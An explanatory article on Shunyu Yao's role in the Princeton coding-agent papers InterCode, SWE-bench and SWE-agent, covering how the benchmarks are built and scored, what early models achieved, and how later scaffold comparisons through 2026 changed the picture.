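# Shunyu Yao's role in SWE-bench and SWE-agent

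## What was Yao's part in this work, and how did it begin with InterCode?

Shunyu Yao (姚顺雨) is a computer scientist who works on language model agents. In an agent, a language model issues commands one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next, until the job ends. In 2023 and 2024, Yao co-wrote three papers at Princeton University about agents that write code. InterCode (2023) turned short coding exercises into interactive tasks. SWE-bench (2023) tested models on real problems from software projects and became the standard measure of coding agents. SWE-agent (2024) gave models a set of commands designed for working on those problems.

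Yao studied at Tsinghua University and earned his PhD at Princeton under Karthik Narasimhan, who had earlier worked on OpenAI's first GPT model. He joined OpenAI in 2024 to develop agents. In December 2025, the Chinese internet company Tencent announced that it had made him its chief AI scientist, reporting to its president (Yu, 2026). He still held the post in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI as Tencent Recruits 28-Year-Old Ex-OpenAI Scientist* (2026).

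Another AI researcher is also named Shunyu Yao in Latin letters, but the last character of his Chinese name is different (姚顺宇). 冯 (2026) compares the two men's careers in *投资人开始堵姚顺宇*. This other Yao trained as a physicist, earned a doctorate at Stanford, and spent a short time at Berkeley before joining Anthropic and then Google DeepMind. The two are easy to confuse because he lists coding agents among his projects at Anthropic, but he did not write the Princeton papers.

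### Issues, patches and ReAct

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code and work on it together, someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature files an *issue*. Someone who has a fix opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code, which the maintainers review and may merge. The change can be written as a *patch*, a file listing the lines to add and remove. Most serious projects also keep *tests*, short programs that run a piece of the code and check that it behaves as it should. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from issues that programmers had already resolved and uses the projects' own tests to grade a model's patch.

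Yao came to coding through ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a method whose paper lists him as the first of seven authors. A model using ReAct writes a thought in ordinary English, then an action such as a search, and reads the result before writing its next thought. The thought doesn't change anything in the outside world, but it adds text to the model's context, which its later choices can build on.

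In Latent Space's *Language Agents*, a podcast interview, Yao traced the idea to text adventure games. A human player who reads that a monster blocks the way works out that they need to get the sword from the next room first. Programs at the time learned by reinforcement, trying moves millions of times and keeping those that scored, without understanding the language. Yao's prototype, from around November 2021, let the program think before it moved, but it did not work very well because the games were too hard. He got the idea to work during an internship at Google by applying it to more practical tasks, such as looking things up in Wikipedia.

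### Who did what

Yao is listed last of four authors on InterCode, fourth of seven on SWE-bench and fifth of seven on SWE-agent. John Yang is listed first on InterCode. Carlos Jimenez and Yang are listed first on the other two papers, marked as equal contributors. Narasimhan is an author on all three.

Apart from that asterisk, there is little evidence of Yao's part in the work. Neither InterCode nor the main text of SWE-agent states what each author did. Author order is weak evidence, though in machine learning the first author usually did most of the work and the last usually supervised it. Yao is listed last on InterCode, after his own adviser, so by that convention he would have supervised the work while still a student. He had already worked with Yang on WebShop (2022), a simulated online store for testing agents, where Yao was joint first author and Yang third.

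Yao is also last author of Reflexion (2023), which describes a method in which a model writes reflections on its failed attempts and then tries again. He told Latent Space that Reflexion was mostly Noah Shinn's work and that his own role was closer to advising.

His part in InterCode seems to have been larger than that. In the same interview, he called the three coding projects a trilogy and described how the first one began. He had been puzzled that almost nobody was working on coding agents. Researchers were training models to write a whole program in one pass, with no chance to run or edit it. Coding seemed to him the best application for agents because a computer can grade the result automatically, and many other tasks, from browsing the web to steering a robot, can be recast as writing code. So he "collaborated with some of the students in Princeton" to create InterCode.

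Yao credits Jimenez and Yang with the idea for SWE-bench, which was to take problems from GitHub that human engineers were already solving. He thought the idea was easy but the engineering was very hard. When he talks about SWE-agent, he says "we" throughout and doesn't single anyone out.

This is one participant's recollection, given after the projects had become well known. The part about SWE-bench is easier to believe because it runs against his own interest. Together with the author lists, his account supports crediting Yao with an early push towards interactive coding, but it counts against calling him the inventor of SWE-bench. The last of the three papers, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), also draws on his earlier work. It has the model write a thought and a command at every step, citing ReAct, and adapts one of its baselines from InterCode.

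### How InterCode works

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) begins by criticizing the coding benchmarks of the day, in which a model received an instruction and produced its code in one go. A typo near the start could spoil everything after it, and the model got no feedback from running its code on a real machine. Human programmers, by contrast, write a little, run it, read the error message and fix it.

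InterCode puts a model in the same position. The model acts by writing code, which runs inside a Docker container, a sealed-off virtual computer that anyone can recreate from a short recipe file, so a command that wipes the disk does no lasting harm. The code's output, including any error messages, goes back to the model as an observation, and the model responds with more code. In the basic design, this continues until the model issues a *submit* command. A scoring function then compares the outcome with that of a reference solution and returns a reward between 0 and 1. Only a reward of 1 counts as a success.

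Yang and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process, written (U, S, A, O, T, R):

- U is the set of instructions a user might give.
- S is the set of states the container can be in, down to every file and every row of a database.
- A is the set of actions, meaning any code plus *submit*, and O is the set of observations.
- T, the transition function, takes the current state and an action and gives the next state.
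- R, the reward function, takes the final state and the *submit* action and gives the score.

"Markov" means that the container's next state depends only on its current state and the action. "Partially observable" matters more in practice, because the model sees only what its commands print, not the state itself. It has to run a command even to learn which tables a database contains.

The team built environments for three languages: Bash (the command language of Linux), SQL (the query language of databases) and Python. They adapted most of their tasks from existing datasets: 200 Bash instructions, 1,034 SQL questions covering 20 databases and 117 Python exercises. They ran their main experiments on Bash and SQL.

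One of the SQL tasks is to find the series name of the television channel that carries the series with the episode "A Love of a Lifetime". GPT-3.5, using a ReAct prompt, first listed the tables and found three, named for cartoons, channels and series. It looked up the columns of a table, then searched the series table for the episode and got the channel number, 700. Next it searched the channel table using a column called "channel_number", which does not exist, and got an error. It looked up that table's columns, saw that the right one was called "id", repeated the search and got "Sky Radio". It submitted this answer on the seventh turn and received a reward of 1.

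Without the ReAct prompt, the same model first queried a made-up table called "table1". It then looked up the real tables but kept guessing column names until it had used all ten turns.

For SQL the reward has a compact formula. Let A be the set of records in the model's last output and G the set in the reference output. Then

reward = (|A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|) × (τ + 1) / 2

The first factor is the share of records that appear in both outputs. The second uses Kendall's τ, which measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). If the right answer has three records and the model returns those three in the right order plus an extra one, the reward is 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, and the attempt counts as a failure.

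InterCode scores Bash tasks differently because many of them change files instead of answering a question. About a third of the reward depends on how closely the last printed output matches the reference, a third on whether the model changed the right files and no others, and a third on whether those files ended up with the right contents. Yang and colleagues concede that they chose the weights arbitrarily, but the weights do not affect the success rates because success requires full marks on all three.

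### What the experiments found

The main comparison is between a single attempt and a mode called Try Again, which gives the model up to ten turns. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved, for four of the seven models in the study.

| Model | SQL, one turn | SQL, up to ten | Bash, one turn | Bash, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
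| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

Every model did better with more turns, but on SQL only OpenAI's models improved much. Google's PaLM 2 started slightly ahead of GPT-4 but barely improved. Interaction helped a lot only when the model could use the feedback.

GPT-4's rise from 9.1% to 73.7% is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, in the one-turn setting the model had to write a query without knowing the names of the tables or columns, which is close to impossible. Yang and colleagues checked how much this mattered by putting the database's schema, its list of tables and columns, into the prompt. GPT-3.5's one-turn score jumped from 10.5% to 67.9%, and ten turns raised it only to 72.8%. The gain from extra turns had fallen from 37 points to 5. They didn't run this check on GPT-4, but most of its gain probably also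 came from discovering the schema. An agent does need to be able to find out what a database contains, but that is a narrower skill than GPT-4's rise suggests.

The reward is the second reason to discount the results. Try Again ends as soon as the reward reaches 1, so the model never has to judge whether it has finished. The prompt also shows the model its reward after every turn, so a reward of 0.75 shows that it is close. Computing the reward requires the right answer, so a programmer at work has no such signal.

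ReAct had no such help, since the model itself decides when to submit, but it still did better on SQL. With GPT-3.5, it solved 58.7% of tasks, compared with 47.3% for Try Again, and took fewer turns. Only 6.9% of its commands failed to run, compared with 46.4% for Try Again. The worked examples in the ReAct prompt may explain part of the difference, since one shows a model listing the tables after a bad guess. Try Again's prompt had no worked examples.

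On Bash the order reversed, with ReAct scoring 20.5% and Try Again 46.5%. Yang and colleagues argue that this is because SQL questions favour exploring and correcting, while Bash instructions favour planning. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Plan & Solve, in which the model writes out a full plan before it acts, scored only 28.0% on Bash. ReAct and Plan & Solve both did worse than GPT-3.5 did with a single attempt and no method (34.5%).

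The scoring rule may partly explain the Bash result. It uses the last printed output, so an agent that moves a file correctly and then lists the folder to check its work could lose marks for the listing. Try Again would have stopped as soon as it succeeded. If that is what happened, the result depends more on when each method stops than on whether written reasoning helps.

After a while, extra turns also stopped raising the success rate. In late turns, models often repeated earlier commands or made small edits to a query that was wrong from the start. For comparison, the authors tried 15 of the SQL tasks themselves under the same ten-turn limit and solved 13. They tended to split a question into several small queries, where the models attempted one large one. The sample is tiny and the authors all knew SQL well, so the result gives only a rough idea of the gap between people and models at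 the time.

Yang and colleagues also tried the framework on capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the player looks for a hidden string of text called the flag. In one, GPT-4 searched a disk image, found the file it needed and submitted the flag, but it failed when the prompt left out a hint about which software to use. They describe this dataset as 100 tasks in one section and as "just four task instances" in their list of limitations, without explaining the difference.

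The larger limitation was the tasks. InterCode had changed how a model works on a coding problem, but most of the problems were still short exercises from older datasets, and models were quickly getting better at such exercises. Yao recalled in the interview that scores on the popular coding benchmarks had risen from about 20% in 2021 to about 95% in 2023. He thought the next step was a harder benchmark.

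## How does SWE-bench test a model, and what did it first show?

In 2023 the standard test for a coding model was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem gives the model a function's opening line and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a handful of tests check the answer. One of the easier problems is to add 1 to every number in a list, which takes a single line of code. Chen and colleagues compared some of the problems to simple software interview questions.

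By mid-2023 the best models could solve most of these. Claude 2, announced in July, scored 71.2% on HumanEval, according to Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023). SWE-bench came out three months later, and the same model resolved 1.96% of its tasks. A HumanEval problem comes with everything needed to solve it, whereas a programmer given a bug report for a large project first has to find the faulty file among several thousand, then change it without breaking anything else.

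### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 popular Python projects, including Django (for building websites), Matplotlib (for drawing charts) and SymPy (for algebra). They reasoned that widely used software tends to have better documentation and tests. The team downloaded all 93,139 of the projects' pull requests and filtered them twice.

The first filter used only GitHub's records. It kept merged pull requests that resolved at least one issue and changed the project's test files, which suggests that the contributor had written a test for the fix. This left 11,407 pull requests.

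For the second filter, the team restored each project to its state just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the pull request, which contained the human fix, and ran the tests again. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They call such a test a *fail-to-pass* test.

They also dropped tasks if the project would not install, or if the tests used a function or class that the fix had introduced, because a model would have no way to guess the name the programmer picked. After all the filtering, 2,294 tasks remained, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

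The process needs little human labour beyond setting up a working installation for each version of each project, so the team could easily add newer tasks. However, none of these filters checks whether an issue contains enough information to solve it. The tasks are also spread unevenly across projects, with 850 (37% of the benchmark) from Django and 11 from the web framework Flask.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The issue averages 195 words, and the code averages about 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, not counting tests. The human fix changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files on average, but a few very large fixes, one of them 5,888 lines long, raise the average line count. The median fix is about 15 lines, usually in a single function.

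### How the scoring works

The model answers with a patch. To grade it, the scoring software restores the old version of the project and adds the tests from the real pull request, which the model has not seen. It then applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch is badly formatted, the software tries to repair it. If the patch still won't apply, the model fails the task.

Fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch solves the issue. A second group, the *pass-to-pass* tests, already passed before the human fix and still passed after it, so a failure here means that the model has broken something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The model has to pass every one of them:

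resolved = the patch applies, and all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass

resolve rate = resolved tasks / all tasks

SWE-bench gives no partial credit. In one of the 2023 experiments, 136 of Claude 2's patches passed all their fail-to-pass tests, but 26 of those broke something else and failed pass-to-pass tests. That left 110 resolved tasks, or 4.8% of the benchmark instead of 5.9%.

However, these tests come only from the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch that breaks code elsewhere in the project can still count as resolving the issue.

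### A failed fix in Sphinx

One of the 12 projects is Sphinx, which builds documentation from descriptions that programmers write inside their code. An extension called Napoleon lets them write these descriptions in a more readable layout and converts them to Sphinx's own markup. According to Sphinx's documentation, when the setting "napoleon_use_param" is on, each of a function's parameters (its inputs) gets its own entry; otherwise they all go into one list.

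In the issue behind the task sphinx-8713, a user reported that Napoleon formatted the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when the setting was on, and included the code that seemed to be at fault. The human fix checks the setting and, if it is on, treats "Other Parameters" like the ordinary "Parameters" section.

Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained, along with the full contents of the file that needed editing. The input was 1,558 lines long. SWE-Llama found the right function and changed it to use the new format, but it left out the check, so the function behaved as if the setting were always on. One of the tests builds documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. The patch failed that test, so the task counted as unresolved.

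A hurried reviewer might have accepted this patch, since it edits the right function and handles the reported case. But it would have changed the documentation of anyone who had turned the setting off.

### The 2023 results

In the first experiments, the team's software chose some files and put them in a prompt with the issue and an example of a patch, and the model wrote its own patch in one attempt. The model was not an agent and couldn't search the project, open a file or run a test. InterCode had criticized this single-attempt format a few months earlier. Jimenez and colleagues presented it as the simplest baseline and encouraged others to try agents.

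Whole projects were too long for any of the models, so the team tried two methods of choosing which files to include. The realistic one was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue. The other, which they called the "oracle" setting, gave the model exactly the files that the human fix had edited. A programmer starting work on an issue would not know which files those were.

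The figures are the percentage of tasks each model resolved.

| Model | Files found by search | Files the human fix edited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96 | 4.80 |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 0.70 | 4.00 |
| SWE-Llama 7B | 0.70 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

To save money, the team ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of the benchmark, 574 tasks, so its 1.74% stands for ten resolved issues.

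The team made SWE-Llama by giving extra training to the open model CodeLlama, which couldn't follow the instructions and tended to write placeholders or unrelated code. They collected 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other projects and trained on the roughly 10,000 that were short enough. The larger version of SWE-Llama nearly matched Claude 2 in the oracle setting but did far worse with search. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that the training caused this, because every file in the training prompts needed editing, while most files that a search turns up do not.

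The tasks models resolved were often small. In one, from the data library xarray, SWE-Llama deleted a stray space at the end of a line of output, exactly as the human fix did.

### Was finding the fault the main problem?

A longer prompt can hold more files, so it is more likely to include the right one. The team tried three lengths, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Prompt limit | Tasks with at least one right file | Claude 2's resolve rate |
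|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 35% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 tokens | 51% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 tokens | 58% | 1.22% |

Claude 2's score first fell by about two tasks, which could easily be chance, and then by about 15, which is harder to dismiss. Even an unchanged score would have been surprising, because the model had the right file far more often. Jimenez and colleagues conclude that models were bad at finding the faulty code in a lot of irrelevant text.

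They tested this by cutting the oracle files down to the lines the human fix changed, plus 15 lines on either side. Claude 2's score rose from 4.8% to 5.9%, and GPT-4's rose from 1.7% to 3.4%. Some of GPT-4's gain may have come only from the shorter input fitting in its prompt, because the full files had been too long in about one task in six.

Irrelevant code therefore hurt performance, but the same experiment suggests that locating the fault was not the biggest obstacle. Claude 2 still failed 94% of the tasks when it was shown almost exactly where to make the change. Some of those failures may be due to missing context, since the trimmed files left out code that a programmer would want to read. In many of the others, Claude 2 must have been unable to work out the right change.

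The patch format was another obstacle, because a patch has to match the existing lines of the file closely or the software can't apply it. In the oracle setting, GPT-4 produced a usable patch for only 34% of its tasks, even after automatic repairs, and Claude 2 for 63%. When Claude 2 rewrote whole files instead, its score fell to 2.2%.

The 2023 scores therefore measure what models did in a single attempt, without running any code and in an awkward format. They are a poor guide to what the same models could have done with better tools. SWE-agent, the team's follow-up, reached 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website.

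### Had the models seen the answers?

The issues and their fixes were public on GitHub, so a model might have seen the answers during training. To check for this, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' scores on tasks from before 2023 with their scores on tasks from 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, while GPT-3.5 solved 0.49% and 0.77%. The SWE-Llama models' scores also changed little. The team took this as a promising sign that models weren't simply reproducing later versions of the code.

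GPT-4 was the exception, resolving 10 of the 513 older tasks in its sample (1.9%) and none of the 61 from 2023. (The paper's summary table gives the first rate as 1.63%, which doesn't match the year-by-year counts.) The gap between older and newer tasks means very little, because at a steady rate of 1.9%, GPT-4 would be expected to resolve about one task in 61, and would resolve none about three times in ten.

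2023 was also the wrong dividing line for GPT-4. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) notes that OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the model's training data, so the tasks from 2022 should have been new to it as well. GPT-4 resolved 4 of the 117 tasks from 2022, a better result than for any other year. Memorised answers would produce the opposite pattern, though four successes are too few to prove anything either.

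The worry was still reasonable, because *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* found that GPT-4 did markedly worse on programming contest problems released after September 2021. The reassuring SWE-bench results are also weaker than they look. Claude 2 resolved only about 11 tasks from 2023, so the check could have missed a small or moderate effect, and it doesn't cover later models. OpenAI wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset from 2024, is "increasingly contaminated".

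### SWE-bench Lite and the limits of the test

Running the full benchmark was expensive, so the team also released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from 11 of the 12 projects. They removed issues that were shorter than 40 words or contained images or outside links. They then removed tasks whose human fix changed more than one file, created or deleted a file, or made more than three separate edits, and sampled from the rest.

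Lite's filters exclude every fix that spans several files, so a score on Lite is not interchangeable with a score on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench website describes Lite as keeping the original's difficulty range, but that is hard to reconcile with excluding those fixes.

One of the two main limits of SWE-bench that Jimenez and colleagues named is that every task is in Python. The team has since addressed this with a Multilingual version, which the SWE-bench website lists as 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages.

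A patch can also pass the tests without being good code. The SWE-bench paper found that models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than a human's. In one task from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a function crashed when a user gave it true/false values instead of numbers. The project already had a routine for checking inputs, and the human fix passed it an extra argument. Claude 2 wrote a new conversion function instead, and its patch passed the tests.

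In another task, from the web library Requests, SWE-Llama fixed the reported error with a small change to one line. The human fix used a helper from the project's own code, which also handled cases that the issue didn't mention. The model's patch counts the same as the human fix under the scoring rule, but Jimenez and colleagues called the model "lucky" and doubted that a human reviewer would have liked the patch.

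## What is an agent-computer interface, and how much did it help?

After releasing SWE-bench, the Princeton group tried to raise scores on it. Yao told Latent Space that researchers usually do this by collecting training data or designing a more complicated agent. The group thought the tools were a more basic problem. Agents working in an ordinary Linux terminal made many mistakes, partly because the terminal gives no feedback after an edit, so the model couldn't tell whether its change was good.

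Human programmers also often prefer something better than a bare terminal. They use applications such as VSCode, which highlight errors and make it easy to move around a large project. But those applications are designed for people, and Yang and colleagues argue in the SWE-agent paper that a language model is a new kind of user with different needs. A model has to process everything in its context, including irrelevant text that a person could skip, which costs money and can make its output worse. The models of early 2024 were also poor at operating windows and menus.

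In the SWE-agent paper, an *agent-computer interface* (ACI) is the set of commands an agent may use and the format in which it receives the computer's responses.

### Four design principles

The team arrived at its design largely by trial and error. They read through runs on practice tasks, looked for what went wrong and changed the interface, then compared several settings on 37 practice tasks. They drew four principles from this:

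- **Commands should be simple.** Many Linux commands have dozens of options. A model needs fewer worked examples to use a command with a few options and a short description.
- **Commands should be compact.** One command should do a whole job, such as replacing several lines of code, so that the agent makes real progress at each step.
- **Feedback should be informative but short.** After an edit, the agent should see the new code, but not the rest of the file.
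- **Guardrails should catch mistakes early.** Models often struggle to recover from their own errors.

### The parts of SWE-agent

SWE-agent adds its own commands to the Linux shell, which the agent can still use. One command searches for file names, another for text within a folder and a third for text within a file. If a search finds more than 50 results, the agent gets only a suggestion to write a narrower query.

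The file viewer shows up to 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to a given line.

The edit command lets the agent replace a range of lines with new text. SWE-agent then checks the code for broken syntax, bad indentation and undefined names. If it finds an error, it undoes the edit and shows the agent the error, the edited code and the original code. The team tried leaving out parts of this message and found that all three helped. Without the edited code, for example, the agent repeated the same command more often.

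This guardrail can also block sensible edits. Suppose an agent is removing one of a function's inputs. If it deletes the input from the function's opening line while the code below still uses it, the checker reports an undefined name and SWE-agent rejects the edit. The agent has to remove the later uses first, or remove everything in one edit.

SWE-agent also shortens the history. It keeps the last five outputs in full and reduces each older one to a single line, so the agent has a record of what it did without rereading file contents that may be out of date.

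### One edit in SymPy

In one example from the paper, the agent had opened a 3,093-line file in the algebra library SymPy. The file solves Diophantine equations, which are equations with whole-number solutions. The viewer showed a passage starting at line 401 that sorts equations into types. Line 404 picks out equations of degree higher than 3, and the next two lines give them the type "general_sum_even" if their coefficients are all 1.

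The agent wrote in its thought that the code should also check that all the powers were the same. It then issued the command `edit 404:407`, followed by new text for those lines that added this check. The viewer displayed the revised passage straight away.

In a plain terminal, the agent would have had to rewrite the whole file or use `sed`, a Linux command that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method shows the result, so the agent would have needed another command to check it.

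Most successful runs also tested the code. In 156 of the 286 tasks that SWE-agent resolved with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the agent began by creating a file, writing code in it and running it, usually to reproduce the bug. Later turns mostly alternated between editing and running code.

### How much the interface helped

Those 286 tasks were 12.47% of SWE-bench's 2,294. The best earlier system had resolved 3.8%, using Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the single-attempt method from the SWE-bench paper. SWE-agent resolved 10.46% with the same model. With GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the 12.47% result, the single-attempt method had resolved 1.31%, so SWE-agent increased that model's score more than ninefold. It also cost much more with GPT-4 Turbo, averaging $1.59 per resolved task, compared with $0.13 for the single-attempt method.

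However, this comparison combines two effects, because SWE-agent both lets the model act and gives it special tools. To separate them, the team adapted a baseline from InterCode in which the model acts through an ordinary Linux shell, and ran it on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. In some versions, the prompt included a demonstration, which is a full record of an agent solving one task.

| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | Resolved |
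|---|---|
| Single attempt, files found by search | 2.7% |
| Shell only, no demonstration | 7.3% |
| Shell only, with demonstration | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent, no demonstration | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent, with demonstration | 18.0% |

The paper gives two figures for the interface's benefit, each with a different baseline. The 10.7 percentage points in its introduction is SWE-agent's gain over the shell agent without a demonstration, while the 64% relative increase in its results is the gain over the shell agent with one. SWE-agent had a demonstration too, so the fairer comparison is its 18.0% against the shell agent's 11.0%, a gap of 7 points or 21 tasks. When neither agent has a demonstration, the gap is 9 points.

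Letting the model act at all raised the score from 2.7% to 11.0%, slightly more than the special interface then added.

### Which parts mattered

The team also changed one part of SWE-agent at a time and ran it on Lite again.

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | – |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| One-by-one search | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
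| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Full history | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |

The smaller differences could be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research showing that scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as 6 points. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent's average varied fairly little over six runs, but a 2.3-point gap on SWE-bench Lite amounts to only seven tasks. The evidence is strongest for the edit command.

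The most surprising result is that the agent scored lower with one-by-one search than when it had no special search commands and had to use standard Linux tools such as `grep`. One-by-one search works like the search box in a text editor, showing one match with the surrounding code until the user presses "next". When a search had many matches, the agent tended to press "next" until it had seen them all, which used up its budget or filled its context. A person would probably have tried a better search term.

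Yao's explanation in the interview is that people can hold only a little in mind at once, so interfaces for people show small pieces of information over many steps. A model, he says, can take in a hundred results together and choose the relevant one. That fits the finding about search, but it can't be a general rule, because showing the whole file also lowered the score. Most of a 3,000-line file is irrelevant to any one bug, unlike a list of matches, which is short and mostly useful.

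Editing remained difficult even with the guardrail. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed. An agent starting to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a successful edit, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and the second, so the drop doesn't prove that the first failure made later ones more likely.

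A better interface could have prevented only some of the failures. The team had GPT-4o sort 248 unresolved runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause, after finding that its labels matched their own 87% of the time. It attributed 23.4% of the runs to a series of failed edits and 52.0% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow.

### mini-SWE-agent

In July 2025, the group behind SWE-agent released a far simpler agent, mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-bench website announced that it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified "in 100 lines of Python". The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Those 100 lines are only the agent's core. The blogger Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, put the whole program at about 9,000 lines.

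mini-SWE-agent leaves out nearly everything that the 2024 experiments had tested. The model gets Bash and no other tools, so it has no special search, viewer, edit command or syntax check, and its full history stays in the prompt. The SWE-agent team's page for the program explains that models have improved so much that a useful agent no longer needs a lot of the earlier interface work. It recommends mini-SWE-agent as the default and the original for people who want to experiment with tools.

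Its scores have kept rising with newer models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 1 September, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

None of this measures how much an interface helps today, because the models changed along with the tools. Measuring this effect requires running the same model in different *scaffolds*. A scaffold, which many recent papers call a harness, is the software around a model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, tools and control loop.

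Published scores suggest the gap narrowed during 2025. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, 63.2% with SWE-agent and its tools, and 63.7% with its developer's scaffold. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% with its developer's scaffold. The runs did not all use the same settings, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

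On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the simple mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex. But the mini-SWE-agent runs cost about twice as much per task, so the model may have scored higher because it did more work.

### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They also reran many of the model-scaffold pairs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average score of four models differed by 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while switching models changed 26%.

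They also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools and ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks. The result was within one task of the normal runs, which resolved 35 or 36. This nearly repeats the 2024 experiment in which removing the edit command lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7.7 points. A sample of 45 tasks could miss a modest effect, but Claude Opus 5 doesn't depend on editing tools the way GPT-4 Turbo did.

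A second comparison reached a similar result for two of its three models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested mini-SWE-agent and two scaffolds with more tools on 642 coding tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than 2 points between scaffolds. The third model, Inkling, scored 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% and 91.6% in the other two. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model only 2.7%, but most of the scores were above 95%, which left little room for differences.

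Weaker models still benefit from ready-made tools. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold and tested variations of it on four models. Tools for reading, searching and editing helped the models that were poor at using Bash, while those that were good at it worked well with Bash alone, at a lower cost. The tools came with automatic error checks after edits, much as in SWE-agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the commands or the checks helped.

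The value of shortening the history also depends on how much room the model has in its context. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which shortening old tool output roughly doubled the share of fail-to-pass tests passed when space was short, but made almost no difference when there was plenty.

Scaffolds can still greatly affect token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the share of tasks solved by the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. Simple scaffolds don't always use fewer tokens. In Liu and Han's tests on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent even though that scaffold's instructions were by far the shortest.

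### Less interface design, or interface design in another place?

The simplest explanation for these results is that better models need less help. A model that can write a correct multi-line edit in Bash gains little from a special edit command. This explanation fits well with Fan and colleagues' split between models that are good at Bash and those that are bad at it.

Another possibility is that the work of fitting models to their tools has moved into training and tool definitions. Yao said in the interview that once researchers realised tool use was important, developers heavily optimised their models for it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points when used in another, while versions without that training varied far less. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with about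 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Even mini-SWE-agent has changed. According to the SWE-bench website, models in version 2 issue commands through *tool calling*, a structured format, whereas version 1 extracted commands from ordinary text.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because training a model to use a terminal also makes it a better model. Either way, the specific commands in SWE-agent now matter much less for strong models on tasks like these. The broader idea has held up better, since a badly designed scaffold can still cause failures. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue when a response reached its length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed.

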